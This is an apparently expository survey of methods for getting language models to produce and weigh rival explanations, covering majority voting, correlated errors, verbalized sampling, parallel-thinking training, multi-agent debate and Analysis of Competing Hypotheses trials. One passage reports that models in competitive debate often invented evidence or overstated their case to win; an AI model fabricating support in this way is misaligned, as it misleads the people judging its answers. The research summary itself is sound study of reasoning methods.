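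*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared voting over 64 samples with taking a single sample on hard science questions. For small language models, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems, and this result replicated on 151 held-out problems. Two rules that used only a few samples to decide whether to vote didn't prevent the harm. But a problem counts as harmed even if its chance of success only fell from 10 percent to zero, so the total loss may be smaller than "most problems" suggests.

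### How often the mistakes coincide

Real chains are neither independent nor identical. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always occur together, N chains are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out, eight attempts at a competition problem are worth 2.6. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand chains are worth only about ten.

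That formula describes how much the split would vary if one repeated the vote, not which answer would win. *Odds Law* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If shared influences add noise but never push the voters below even odds of being right, a large enough vote still gets the correct answer. If those influences make most voters wrong together on some questions, adding voters won't correct the result on those questions.

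Reasoning seems to make a single model's wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing anything else, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. When answers were free-form, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43 and 65 percent of the number without it. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, after correction for the number of comparisons.

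*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran Google's Gemini three times on video questions whose answers viewers have to infer from what they see. The majority answer scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of an ordinary single call. Two or more of the runs often shared the same misreading of the scene, such as counting one person twice across two shots or confusing an actor's viewpoint with that of somebody off screen.

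Different models also tend to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, since each question had three wrong options. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Even so, models seem to be becoming less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

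Two studies from 2026 show this effect in panels of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. By the formula above, their average error correlation was roughly 0.44. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Equal votes for weak and strong models probably explain part of the gap, but a rule that only counts votes also cannot identify when a minority is right.

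*Model Capability Dominates* tested whether chains make different errors when each is told to reason differently. In a mathematics competition, it assigned strategies such as "small cases first" and "work backwards" to different attempts, but this didn't help. Choosing a more capable model mattered much more.

### What the vote discards

Suppose ten chains about the fall in sales give "the price rise" four times, "a new competitor" three times and "customers going to the shop across the road" three times. The price rise wins if one counts exact words, but the competitor wins by 6 to 4 if the last two phrases mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency only works where the final answers come from a fixed set, or where there is a way to tell whether two answers agree. For causal explanations, deciding which answers match is a large part of the work and determines which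 explanation wins.

Even after the answers have been sorted, the reader gets only "a new competitor". The vote discards the price rise, which may be the right explanation, along with the reasons for each answer. Some of the six chains might have reached the winning answer because the losses were greatest near the competitor's shop, and others merely because competitors often take customers, but the vote counts them equally. A winning answer can also rest on false statements. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, sampled chains correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous American Albany, but got the populations slightly wrong.

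Majority voting also gives the same output for a 9 to 1 split and a 6 to 4 split. If the vote shares were reliable probabilities, a test that identified the correct answer would provide an average of 0.47 bits of information in the first case and 0.97 in the second. A manager might reasonably act on a 9 to 1 split but check some branches before acting on a 6 to 4 split.

However, the shares are not trustworthy probabilities. Ten chains are a small sample. If a model gives some answer 75 percent of the time, ten chains will split 9 to 1 in its favor in about 19 percent of cases and 6 to 4 in about 15 percent, so the same model could easily produce either split on the same question. More chains would reduce this noise, but they would only give a more exact estimate of how often the model gives the answer, which can differ a lot from how likely the answer is to be true.

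Hu and colleagues compared agreement among samples with accuracy on questions that require combining two to four facts. When three samples all agreed, the shared answer was right only 52 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 74 percent for Ministral. When all three differed, accuracy fell to 16 percent for Llama and 19 percent for Ministral. Disagreement was therefore a much more reliable sign of a wrong answer than agreement was of a right one. A debate between two copies of Llama would have corrected the vote on 47 questions, including 17 where the vote had been unanimous.

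Majority voting can discard correct answers fairly often. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, drew 256 chains per problem from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a hard mathematics competition. Majority-vote accuracy stopped improving after about 20 chains, but the share of problems with at least one correct chain kept rising.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

One can ask a model for several answers in a single output instead of sampling many times and keeping one answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five responses, each with a probability. One can prompt for a sample from the whole distribution or only for responses that each have a probability below 0.10.

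They designed it to counter mode collapse, which they trace partly to the people whose ratings developers use in training. Among 6,874 pairs of responses that had equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. In their model of training, the reward for a response is its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the original model, the one that had only learned to continue text. Training maximises this reward with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to the original ones raised to the power

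γ = 1 + α/β.

Any preference for typical text (α above 0) makes γ greater than 1, which increases the most typical response's lead. If the original model split two equally good answers 60 to 40 and γ were 5, the trained model would split them 88 to 12.

Zhang and colleagues argue that what a model's output collapses to depends on the request. A model asked for one joke about coffee gives the most typical joke, but if asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical distribution of jokes, which is closer to the variety it originally learned. When they asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three ordinary attempts all continued with a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song. The method made creative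 writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse on their measure of difference in meaning, and more capable models gained more.

It is less clear whether asking for probabilities helps. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a plain request for several jokes and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, so the plain list gave most of the improvement. For poems, the list helped less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no general advantage over asking for all the answers in a list. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the correct answers when asked plainly for up to 100, and 78 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. In a list, the model can condition on its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate samples.

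The meaning of the stated probabilities is a bigger problem for causal questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for names of US states, the average probabilities closely matched how often each name occurs in a large collection of web text. That is a success if the aim is to recover what the model learned from text, but California is no more correct an answer than Wyoming. If the same happened with the fall in sales, the probability given to "a new competitor" would reflect how often people write about competitors, regardless of the evidence from the branches. At best, it could serve as a rough prior weight. Asking for unlikely responses might still help find explanations the list would otherwise lack, though Zhang and colleagues did not test causal explanations. A different approach is to reward a model during training for a good set of answers and probabilities.

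### Training a model to branch and merge

All these methods leave the model unchanged. In parallel thinking, developers train the model to split its reasoning into branches and then combine them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Parallel-R1*. When the model writes a special marker, the software pauses the main chain and starts several branches. Once these finish, the model summarizes them and continues from there. It can branch any number of times.

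Text in this format is rare, so a larger model generated training examples. It produced usable ones for 84 percent of the easy GSM8K problems but for none of the harder problems. Training therefore began with imitation of the easy examples. The second stage used reinforcement learning on easy problems and rewarded only correct answers that contained a branch. The last stage used hard problems and rewarded correctness alone. The trained model averaged 48.9 percent on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems.

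Branching was easily lost during training. In a second version, which prevents branches from reading each other, only 13.6 percent of responses still contained branches when training rewarded correct answers alone. Rewarding the branches directly raised this to 80.3 percent, but accuracy on one of the tests fell from 69.7 to 59.4 percent. Alternating the two rewards kept branches in 63 percent of responses with little loss of accuracy.

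The branches also moved towards the end of the response as training went on. Early on, the model branched to look for a solution. Later it tended to find an answer in a single chain and then branch to check it. Zheng and colleagues see this as a cautious way to secure the reward, which seems right. But this is a bad sign for anyone who wants rival explanations, because branches that start after the model has written an answer are likely to support it.

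Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, trained their own copy of this model and examined 1,156 of its parallel blocks, each with two branches. They used GPT-5 mini to compare the approach, structure and techniques of each pair, and 62 percent of the pairs scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. Many were essentially paraphrases. This happens because the reward depends on the final answer, so if one approach works most reliably, training makes it more probable in every branch.

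Their results also cast doubt on how much branching had helped. Their copy averaged 44.8 percent on the same four tests, and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 44.6, a far smaller difference than Zheng and colleagues had reported.

### Keeping the branches apart

Qian and colleagues' remedy is to add a small reward for branches that start differently, hoping they will also continue differently. In the version that worked best, only the first token of each branch has to differ, and the reward applies in two of every ten training steps. The average across seven accuracy measures rose from 49.3 to 51.3 percent. (For one of the seven, the paper gives 43.3 percent in one place and 40.2 in another for what should be the same result. With the lower figure, the average would be 50.8.) Rewarding low word overlap between whole branches gave an average of 47.8 percent, worse than using no diversity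 reward.

The trained branches shared far fewer words, and GPT-5 mini also rated their approaches as more varied. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that two branches can start differently and still follow the same strategy. For example, "Object B does it" and "The cause is object B" would earn the full reward, although both name the same cause.

Their own example shows how little a second branch may add. The problem asks how many complex numbers satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The older model made an algebra mistake, got eight, and opened two branches that both repeated the mistake. The new model correctly got seven. Its branches, one algebraic and one loosely geometric, both concluded that the size of z must be 0 or 1, which the older model had also worked out. After the branches merged, the new model used its main chain to do the step that the older model had got wrong,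 so the branches did not correct anything here.

To make the chains differ, Guo and colleagues train a model to first write four short outlines of ways to solve the problem. The model writes them one after another, so it can consider the earlier outlines when writing each new one. It then follows each outline in a separate branch. Training alternates between writing outlines and following them. The reward for a set of outlines is the average success rate of the branches that follow it, and a branch is rewarded if its answer is right.

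The outlines lowered accuracy at first, when the model had only been trained to imitate examples. After reinforcement learning, voting over four branches scored 40.5 percent on six mathematics tests with outlines and 36.6 percent without. Most of that gain came from better individual branches, since the accuracy of a randomly picked branch rose from 35.5 to 38.5 percent. Voting added about two points with outlines and one without. The share of problems with at least one correct branch rose from 47.2 to 50.6 percent, which is better evidence of wider exploration than the gain in voting accuracy.

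The outline reward does not encourage variety, however, because four copies of the best outline would score at least as high as four different ones. Guo and colleagues also report that the number of distinct answers in 256 samples rose from 23.5 to 27.6 per problem. Because each problem has one right answer, nearly all of the additional answers must have been wrong.

### Different routes and different causes

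The success of these methods in mathematics is little evidence of whether they produce rival causal models. Two valid solutions to Henry's bike trip can use different steps but must give the same distance, so when both reach 25, each supports the other. Rival explanations of the fall in sales make different predictions, for example about what would happen if somebody lowered the price. If ten chains all start from the assumption that a competitor took the customers, their agreement adds no evidence that it did, however different their arguments look. The video questions are closer to the sales example than to the mathematics problems, and voting on them kept the misreading that the chains shared.

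No result here shows that sampling, verbalized sampling or parallel thinking makes a language model use more causal models. The studies measured accuracy, the number of distinct answers, word overlap, similarity of meaning and another model's ratings of how alike two texts were. A direct test would group the chains by what they predict about cases nobody has checked. Even then, different predictions would not prove different causal models, because a chain can make a mistake.

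Sampling could still supply hypotheses for a list like the one in GX-Chen and colleagues' Blicket procedure, either through repeated samples or through requests for unlikely explanations. Giving each hypothesis the same starting weight would then matter even more, because an explanation may come up often only because the chains share a mistake.

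## Prompting for different perspectives and staging debates

Sampling leaves it to chance whether the answers differ. One can also ask for differences directly, by giving the model a different role or side to argue, or by showing it what other copies of it have written and asking it to respond. All of these methods change the text, but whether they also change the causal model behind it depends a good deal on the exact request.

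### Three kinds of prompt

Assigning a role is the simplest. A prompt about the fall in sales might read:

> You are a pricing analyst. What most likely caused the fall in sales in March?

The model can then answer the same question as a shop manager and as a town planner. A role changes the tone of the answer and may draw on different parts of the model's knowledge, so the pricing analyst will probably mention the price rise. But the role gives the model no new facts, and the analyst, manager and planner may all blame the competitor in different words.

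Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave roles to copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the GSM8K word problems, the roles included a mathematician, an economist and a lawyer, whose prompt read "You are good at law, politics, and history". Individual copies got 80 percent right on average with these roles and 87 percent without them, while a vote among five copies scored about 94 percent either way. On professional medicine questions, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, the vote scored 79.4 percent without roles and 82.4 percent with them, a gain of eight correct answers out of 272. Relevant expertise may therefore help a little.

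A second approach asks for the strongest opposing account:

> Suppose the new competitor is not the main cause. Make the strongest case for another cause, and name something we could check to tell the two explanations apart.

This prompt rules out the favoured conclusion, so the model has to change at least one of its assumptions. Without the final request, it could just criticise the first explanation, for example by pointing out that the competitor opened late in the month, which may be a fair objection but isn't a rival explanation. Asking for a disagreement that somebody could check comes closer to asking for a different causal structure.

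In a debate, several copies of a model, usually called agents, answer the question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons:

> Here are the other agents' answers and reasons. They may be wrong. Keep or revise your answer, and explain why.

After a few rounds of debate, the most common answer wins. At the start, copies of one model differ only because of random sampling. Afterwards they differ in what they have read, but hardly at all if every copy reads everything. The debate can spread an assumption that one copy happened to make, but it adds no knowledge that the model lacked. A debate between different models can add some.

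### Two models argue about cause and effect

*CRAwDAD*, which Vamosi and Forkert presented at a conference in May 2026, reports the debate experiment most directly relevant to causal judgment. They used CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions that each describe what affects what and usually give some probabilities. The questions come at three levels. "Seeing" questions ask about associations, such as whether students who drink coffee get better marks. "Doing" questions ask what would happen if somebody made the students drink coffee. "Imagining" questions ask whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85 percent, would have scored lower without it. Some questions use absurd or invented causes ("zory affects gwet") so that general knowledge doesn't help.

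The debaters were Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both open reasoning models from 2025.

1. One model, picked at random, works through a set series of steps for causal analysis. It gives an answer, a short rationale and its confidence.
2. The other model reads the rationale and looks for flaws. If it agrees with the answer, the debate ends.
3. If it disagrees, the first model reads the criticism and either gives way or defends its answer.
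4. If the first model defends its answer, the second replies, and that reply gives the final answer.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 debated whether talent affects effort, given that both help students get into elite institutions and that the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation is strong. Qwen3 replied that looking only at admitted students creates the correlation, since a less talented student must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then correctly changed its answer to no.

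The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

| Questions | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | DeepSeek-R1 before | DeepSeek-R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 93.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Doing | 89.8% | 93.5% | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| Imagining | 71.5% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| All | 84.2% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 87.5% |

The models' final scores differ by two points even though they ended in agreement on all but 148 questions, apparently because each model's score covers the questions on which it spoke first. Debate did better than the stronger model, Qwen3, did alone, since even the debates that DeepSeek-R1 opened ended with more right answers. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with over 90 percent confidence.

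However, Vamosi and Forkert mainly compared the final answers with the models' first answers, and did not test whether a model would have gained as much by checking its own work. Nearly 23 percent of DeepSeek-R1's replies during debate had at most 100 characters, and some were only "yes" or "no". If a bare "no" is enough to make Qwen3 find its mistake, a request to check again might work just as well. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also lists debate between two copies of the same model as a test there was no time to run, so the benefit of using different models is unknown.

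A bigger limitation here is that every CLadder question supplies the causal model. The debaters argued about what followed from it, as in the talent example, where nobody disputed what caused admission. The results are good evidence that two models can catch each other's errors in causal reasoning, but little evidence about whether debate would produce rival explanations for the fall in sales, where nobody supplies the causal model.

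### Why an exchange of answers may add nothing

Choi and colleagues proved a theorem about debates between copies of one model. One can picture each agent's belief as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball and puts it back. If three of its five balls represent the right answer, it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it has seen, including its own.

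Suppose *a* of an agent's *S* balls are right, so that its belief in the right answer is p = a/S. It sees *n* answers, each with the same probability *p* of being right, and therefore adds *np* right balls on average. Its expected belief after the round is

(a + np) / (S + n) = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

If five agents each start with three right balls out of five, a round in which everyone is right raises each agent's belief to 8/10, and a round in which only one is right lowers it to 4/10. Over many debates, the average belief stays at 0.6. The process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

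Voting helps in this model because it combines several independent answers. It raises the five agents' chance of being right from 60 percent to 68 percent, as calculated earlier. Debate slightly reduces this gain because, after one round, all the urns have the same contents and the agents are more likely to be wrong together. A vote taken then is right 67 percent of the time.

The proof assumes a fixed list of answers and agents that give every answer they see the same weight, whoever wrote it. It also assumes that the answers an agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as its own, which holds when the agents start out identical and all read one another. Most importantly, it assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a flawless argument has the same effect as a wild guess. People stage debates because they hope good arguments will persuade better than bad ones, and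 the theorem's assumptions rule that out. The theorem shows that exchanging answers is not enough, but experiments are needed to find out whether the arguments make a difference.

If right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, the average belief in the right answer rises during debate. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme case by preventing agents from changing their answers once they were right. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50 to 68 percent, but it requires knowing the right answers beforehand. They also tried two rules that don't require this knowledge. Under one, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, and under the other, they adopt the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both raised the average score for two-round debates from 73 to 76 percent, while a vote without debate scored 77.

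The theorem can also fail for individual agents if they read only some of the others' answers. It can fail when different models are mixed, too, because a weak agent then sees answers better than its own. Even with mixed models, the group's pooled belief stays the same on average if all the agents read all the answers and are equally easy to sway.

In real debates, the average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat on several tests, as the theorem predicts, but there were clear exceptions. On formal logic, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49 to 40 percent over five rounds. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63 to 70 percent between the first round and the second. The arguments, or at least something besides the count of answers, evidently raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

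### Debate against simpler methods

Over seven tests, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72 percent, compared with 74 for the best form of debate and 77 for a plain vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 62, 70 and 72, in the same order. Debate beat voting on some tests, such as commonsense questions with Qwen (86 percent against 83). With three GPT-4 agents on four tests, debate and voting differed by at most about 1.5 points.

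Debate's earlier reputation may come partly from how software extracted the final answers. On GSM8K, when Choi and colleagues used an extraction method from earlier research, debate scored 75 percent and voting 67. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89 percent and voting 94.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes a comparison that the causal debate study lacks. Each team consisted of ten copies of a small model. Each agent gave a first answer and had two chances to revise it, and then the team voted. In the debate condition, agents saw the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. In isolated self-correction, they saw only their own previous answer. In a third condition, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the teams on GSM-Hard, a set of school arithmetic problems with unusually large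 numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions.

| Test and model | Single attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
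| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every comparison, though for Llama the differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better when shown text about unrelated problems than when shown its peers' work on the same problem, which suggests that much of the improvement came simply from prompting the model to reconsider.

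The most striking result, Ministral's 20.7 percent with debate against 48.3 with self-correction, is also the least reliable. It comes from only 100 GSM-Hard problems, with each answer limited to 350 tokens. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard, the same limit cut off so many of Ministral's answers during debate that 82 percent were invalid, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 for that test but kept 350 for GSM-Hard. Unfinished answers, rather than bad persuasion, may therefore explain part of Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard. The other significant gaps between debate and self-correction were only two to six points.

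### How a correct minority disappears

The main danger in debate is conformity, where agents adopt an answer because the group holds it. After debating MMLU-Hard questions, an average of 90 percent of the Qwen agents agreed with their team's most common answer, compared with 82 percent after self-correction. Yet the debating teams were right less often, as the table shows. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74 percent of the questions, but the answer chosen by vote was right on only 61 percent.

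Following the majority can help an agent, since the majority is often right. In these debates, agents with a wrong answer corrected it 19 percent of the time, and agents with a right answer dropped it 13 percent of the time. Because more of the initial answers were right than wrong, these changes roughly cancelled out. The debates made the agents' answers more alike but not much more accurate on average.

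Small changes to the set-up did not prevent this. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 69 percent of the time when they read two peers' responses and 73 percent when they read nine. Sampling at a higher temperature made the first answers more varied, but the agents ended up agreeing just as much.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found the same problem in teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. In a team of one Llama and two weaker Mistral agents, the team's vote on general-knowledge questions was right 40 percent of the time before debate and 28 percent after it. Llama alone scored 56 percent. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff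 for each correct answer and should maximise it did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Conformity does harm even when the majority is right, because it hides disagreement that would prompt useful checks. Suppose six of ten agents blame the competitor for the fall in sales and four blame the price rise. If all ten blame the competitor after two rounds, with no new evidence, the manager sees a unanimous verdict and has no reason to make the easy check of looking at the branches that kept their old prices.

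The agents' stated confidence doesn't reflect their initial disagreement either. In the causal debates, models that changed their answer often became considerably more confident in the new one, and models that kept their answer became no less confident in it. The models initially disagreed on about a quarter of the "imagining" questions, but still disagreed on very few by the end. After debating MMLU-Hard questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents stated an average confidence of 95 percent, although only 60 percent of their answers were right. They were 1.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 4.2 points after self-correction.

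### When debate does help

Debate can help more when the agents have different information and good reason to share it. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in text written by GPT-4. The models in a pair often missed different mistakes. A perfect judge who picked the right verdict whenever either model gave it would have made 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model in the pair.

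The researchers compared three sets of instructions. In competitive debate, each model had to convince a judge of an assigned side. In consensus debate, the models tried to agree. In collaborative debate, each had to supply evidence the other had missed, concede good points and look for weaknesses in its own case. The models also had to quote the text exactly, and software checked the quotations. A judge, played by one of the two models, then read the whole discussion.

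The score, F2, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 62.1 in competitive debate, 82.1 in consensus debate and 83.5 in collaborative debate. Collaborative debate also beat self-consistency and voting when these used as many tokens. But the gain depended on the partner model being good enough. With the weaker Mistral Small, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4 in collaborative debate, slightly less than it did alone.

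Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case. Chen and colleagues explain this with a result from game theory. A debater who only wants to win gains nothing by being informative if the judge ignores the debaters, and a judge has no reason to listen to uninformative debaters. Neither then has a reason to change, so competition doesn't guarantee improvement. This is only a worst case, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that others have found competitive debates that do inform the judge. Their matching proof in favour of collaboration assumes that debaters aim to inform. Prompting debaters to do so doesn't ensure that they will, so the measured scores are better evidence than the proof.

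These results suggest that a model asked for the strongest opposing account may make up support for it. For the fall in sales, one could ask the model to quote the figures it relies on and identify which ones fit the other explanation better.

Debate among different models can also improve their accuracy but still leave it below that of a single model. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, debating raised the score of a team with one agent of each model from 58 to 63 percent on general-knowledge questions, but GPT-4o-mini scored 83 percent by itself.

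The best way to end a discussion seems to depend on the task. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with its own expert role, either talk until they agreed or discuss for three rounds and then vote. Requiring consensus worked better on knowledge tests, by 2.8 points on average. Voting worked better on reasoning tests, by 13.2 points, but nearly all of that gain came from two of the three tests. On murder mysteries, the closest of these tests to choosing between rival explanations, voting scored 55 percent, compared with 28 percent for consensus and 30 percent for a single copy reasoning step by step.

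### Setting up a debate

Each agent should give its answer and reasons before reading any other agent's. Kaesberg and colleagues found that independent first drafts improved results by up to 3.3 percent, and that more rounds of discussion before a vote tended to lower accuracy. The first drafts are also worth saving because they are the only record of how much the agents disagreed before influencing each other.

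Different underlying models are better than copies of one model, provided they are about equally good, but even different models share many errors. Starting a debate only when the drafts disagree saves a lot of work. In the causal debates, the models' first answers agreed on 93 percent of the "seeing" questions. However, when the drafts share a mistake, no debate starts that could catch it.

For causal questions, each draft should contain more than a conclusion. A suitable prompt might be:

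> Name the cause, say what would have happened without it, and give one observation that would count against your explanation.

The answers help show whether two agents really disagree. They also let an agent challenge a particular prediction instead of the other's general conclusion.

An agent that changes its answer should have to name the fact or flaw that justified the change. In the talent example, DeepSeek-R1 could point to how the students were selected. If an agent can cite only the other agents' disagreement, its original explanation should stay on the list. The stated reason may not be what changed the answer, but someone can check whether it is true.

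## Weighing the explanations against the evidence

A list of rival explanations is useful only if each gets roughly the weight it deserves. Intelligence analysts have a procedure for this weighing, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which researchers have tested on people in several randomised experiments. The results are mostly disappointing and suggest that asking a language model to consider the alternatives may not improve its conclusions either.

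### Counting the evidence against each hypothesis

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from highly inconsistent (−2) to highly consistent (2). The analyst removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, since they don't help to choose between hypotheses. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future observations that would change it.

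ACH ignores the positive ratings deliberately, because Heuer thought that analysts pile up evidence for a favourite hypothesis without noticing that it fits the rivals just as well. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses. But ACH can also miss evidence that does. An item with a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another may get no negative rating, although it favours the first by almost 2 to 1.

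Suppose a manager has three pieces of evidence about the fall in sales in March. The table gives the probability of each under two explanations.

| Evidence | If the price rise did it | If the competitor did it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend sales fell most | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fewer people signed up for a loyalty card | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Branches that kept the old prices sold as much as before | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If any probability below 0.5 counts as inconsistent, the price rise has two items against it and the competitor has one, so counting favours the competitor. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities in each column instead. Starting from even odds, and if the items are independent, the probability that the price rise did it is

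0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.144 / 0.18 = 0.8.

The two methods disagree because the items differ so much in strength. The first two each favour the competitor by 3 to 2, while the third favours the price rise by 9 to 1. An analyst could rate the third item as highly inconsistent with the competitor, but that would only produce a tie at −2. Dropping the first two items as uninformative would give the right answer here, but ACH has no rule for how informative an item must be to stay in the table.

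ACH also doesn't account for prior weights. If competitors cause such falls four times as often as price rises do, that cancels the 4 to 1 odds from the evidence and makes the two explanations equally likely.

Bayes' rule requires probabilities that nobody has measured, and part of ACH's appeal is that it doesn't. Rough numbers are often good enough, though. With 0.7 and 0.2 for the third item instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the price rise is still the most probable explanation, at 61 percent. The result also depends on the assumption of independence, which means that once one knows which explanation is true, learning one item doesn't change the probability of another. If the first two items were two reports of the same fact, they should count only once, and the probability of the price rise would be 86 percent.

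### Trials with analysts, students and expert witnesses

The most thorough trial used a puzzle with a known answer. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty UK intelligence analysts to ACH or to a control group. The ACH group had half a day of training and then had to use the method, while the control group could work however they liked.

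The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts also knew twelve facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, he most likely belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe, with a probability of 46 percent. The Dengo, the largest tribe, came next at 31 percent.

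| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve facts | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but less consistent, and it didn't make them more accurate. Nine of the 25 in the ACH group reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, while all 16 control analysts whose working the researchers could check were consistent. Only five of the 25 followed Heuer's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. The trial therefore shows the effect of learning ACH, which may differ from the effect of applying it strictly.

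The same analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 154 percent in the control group and 177 percent in the ACH group. The average error per probability was 21 percentage points in the control group and 26 in the ACH group, a difference that could be due to chance. The one clear benefit of ACH was in rating how useful each fact was. The ACH group's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the facts' real value, against 0.17 for the control group. But within the ACH group, the analysts with the best ratings were no more accurate about the tribes.

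Simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH. Across both groups, the average error was 23 points. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 cut the error to 15, and averaging all fifty adjusted sets cut it to 9. Averaging the sets from just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

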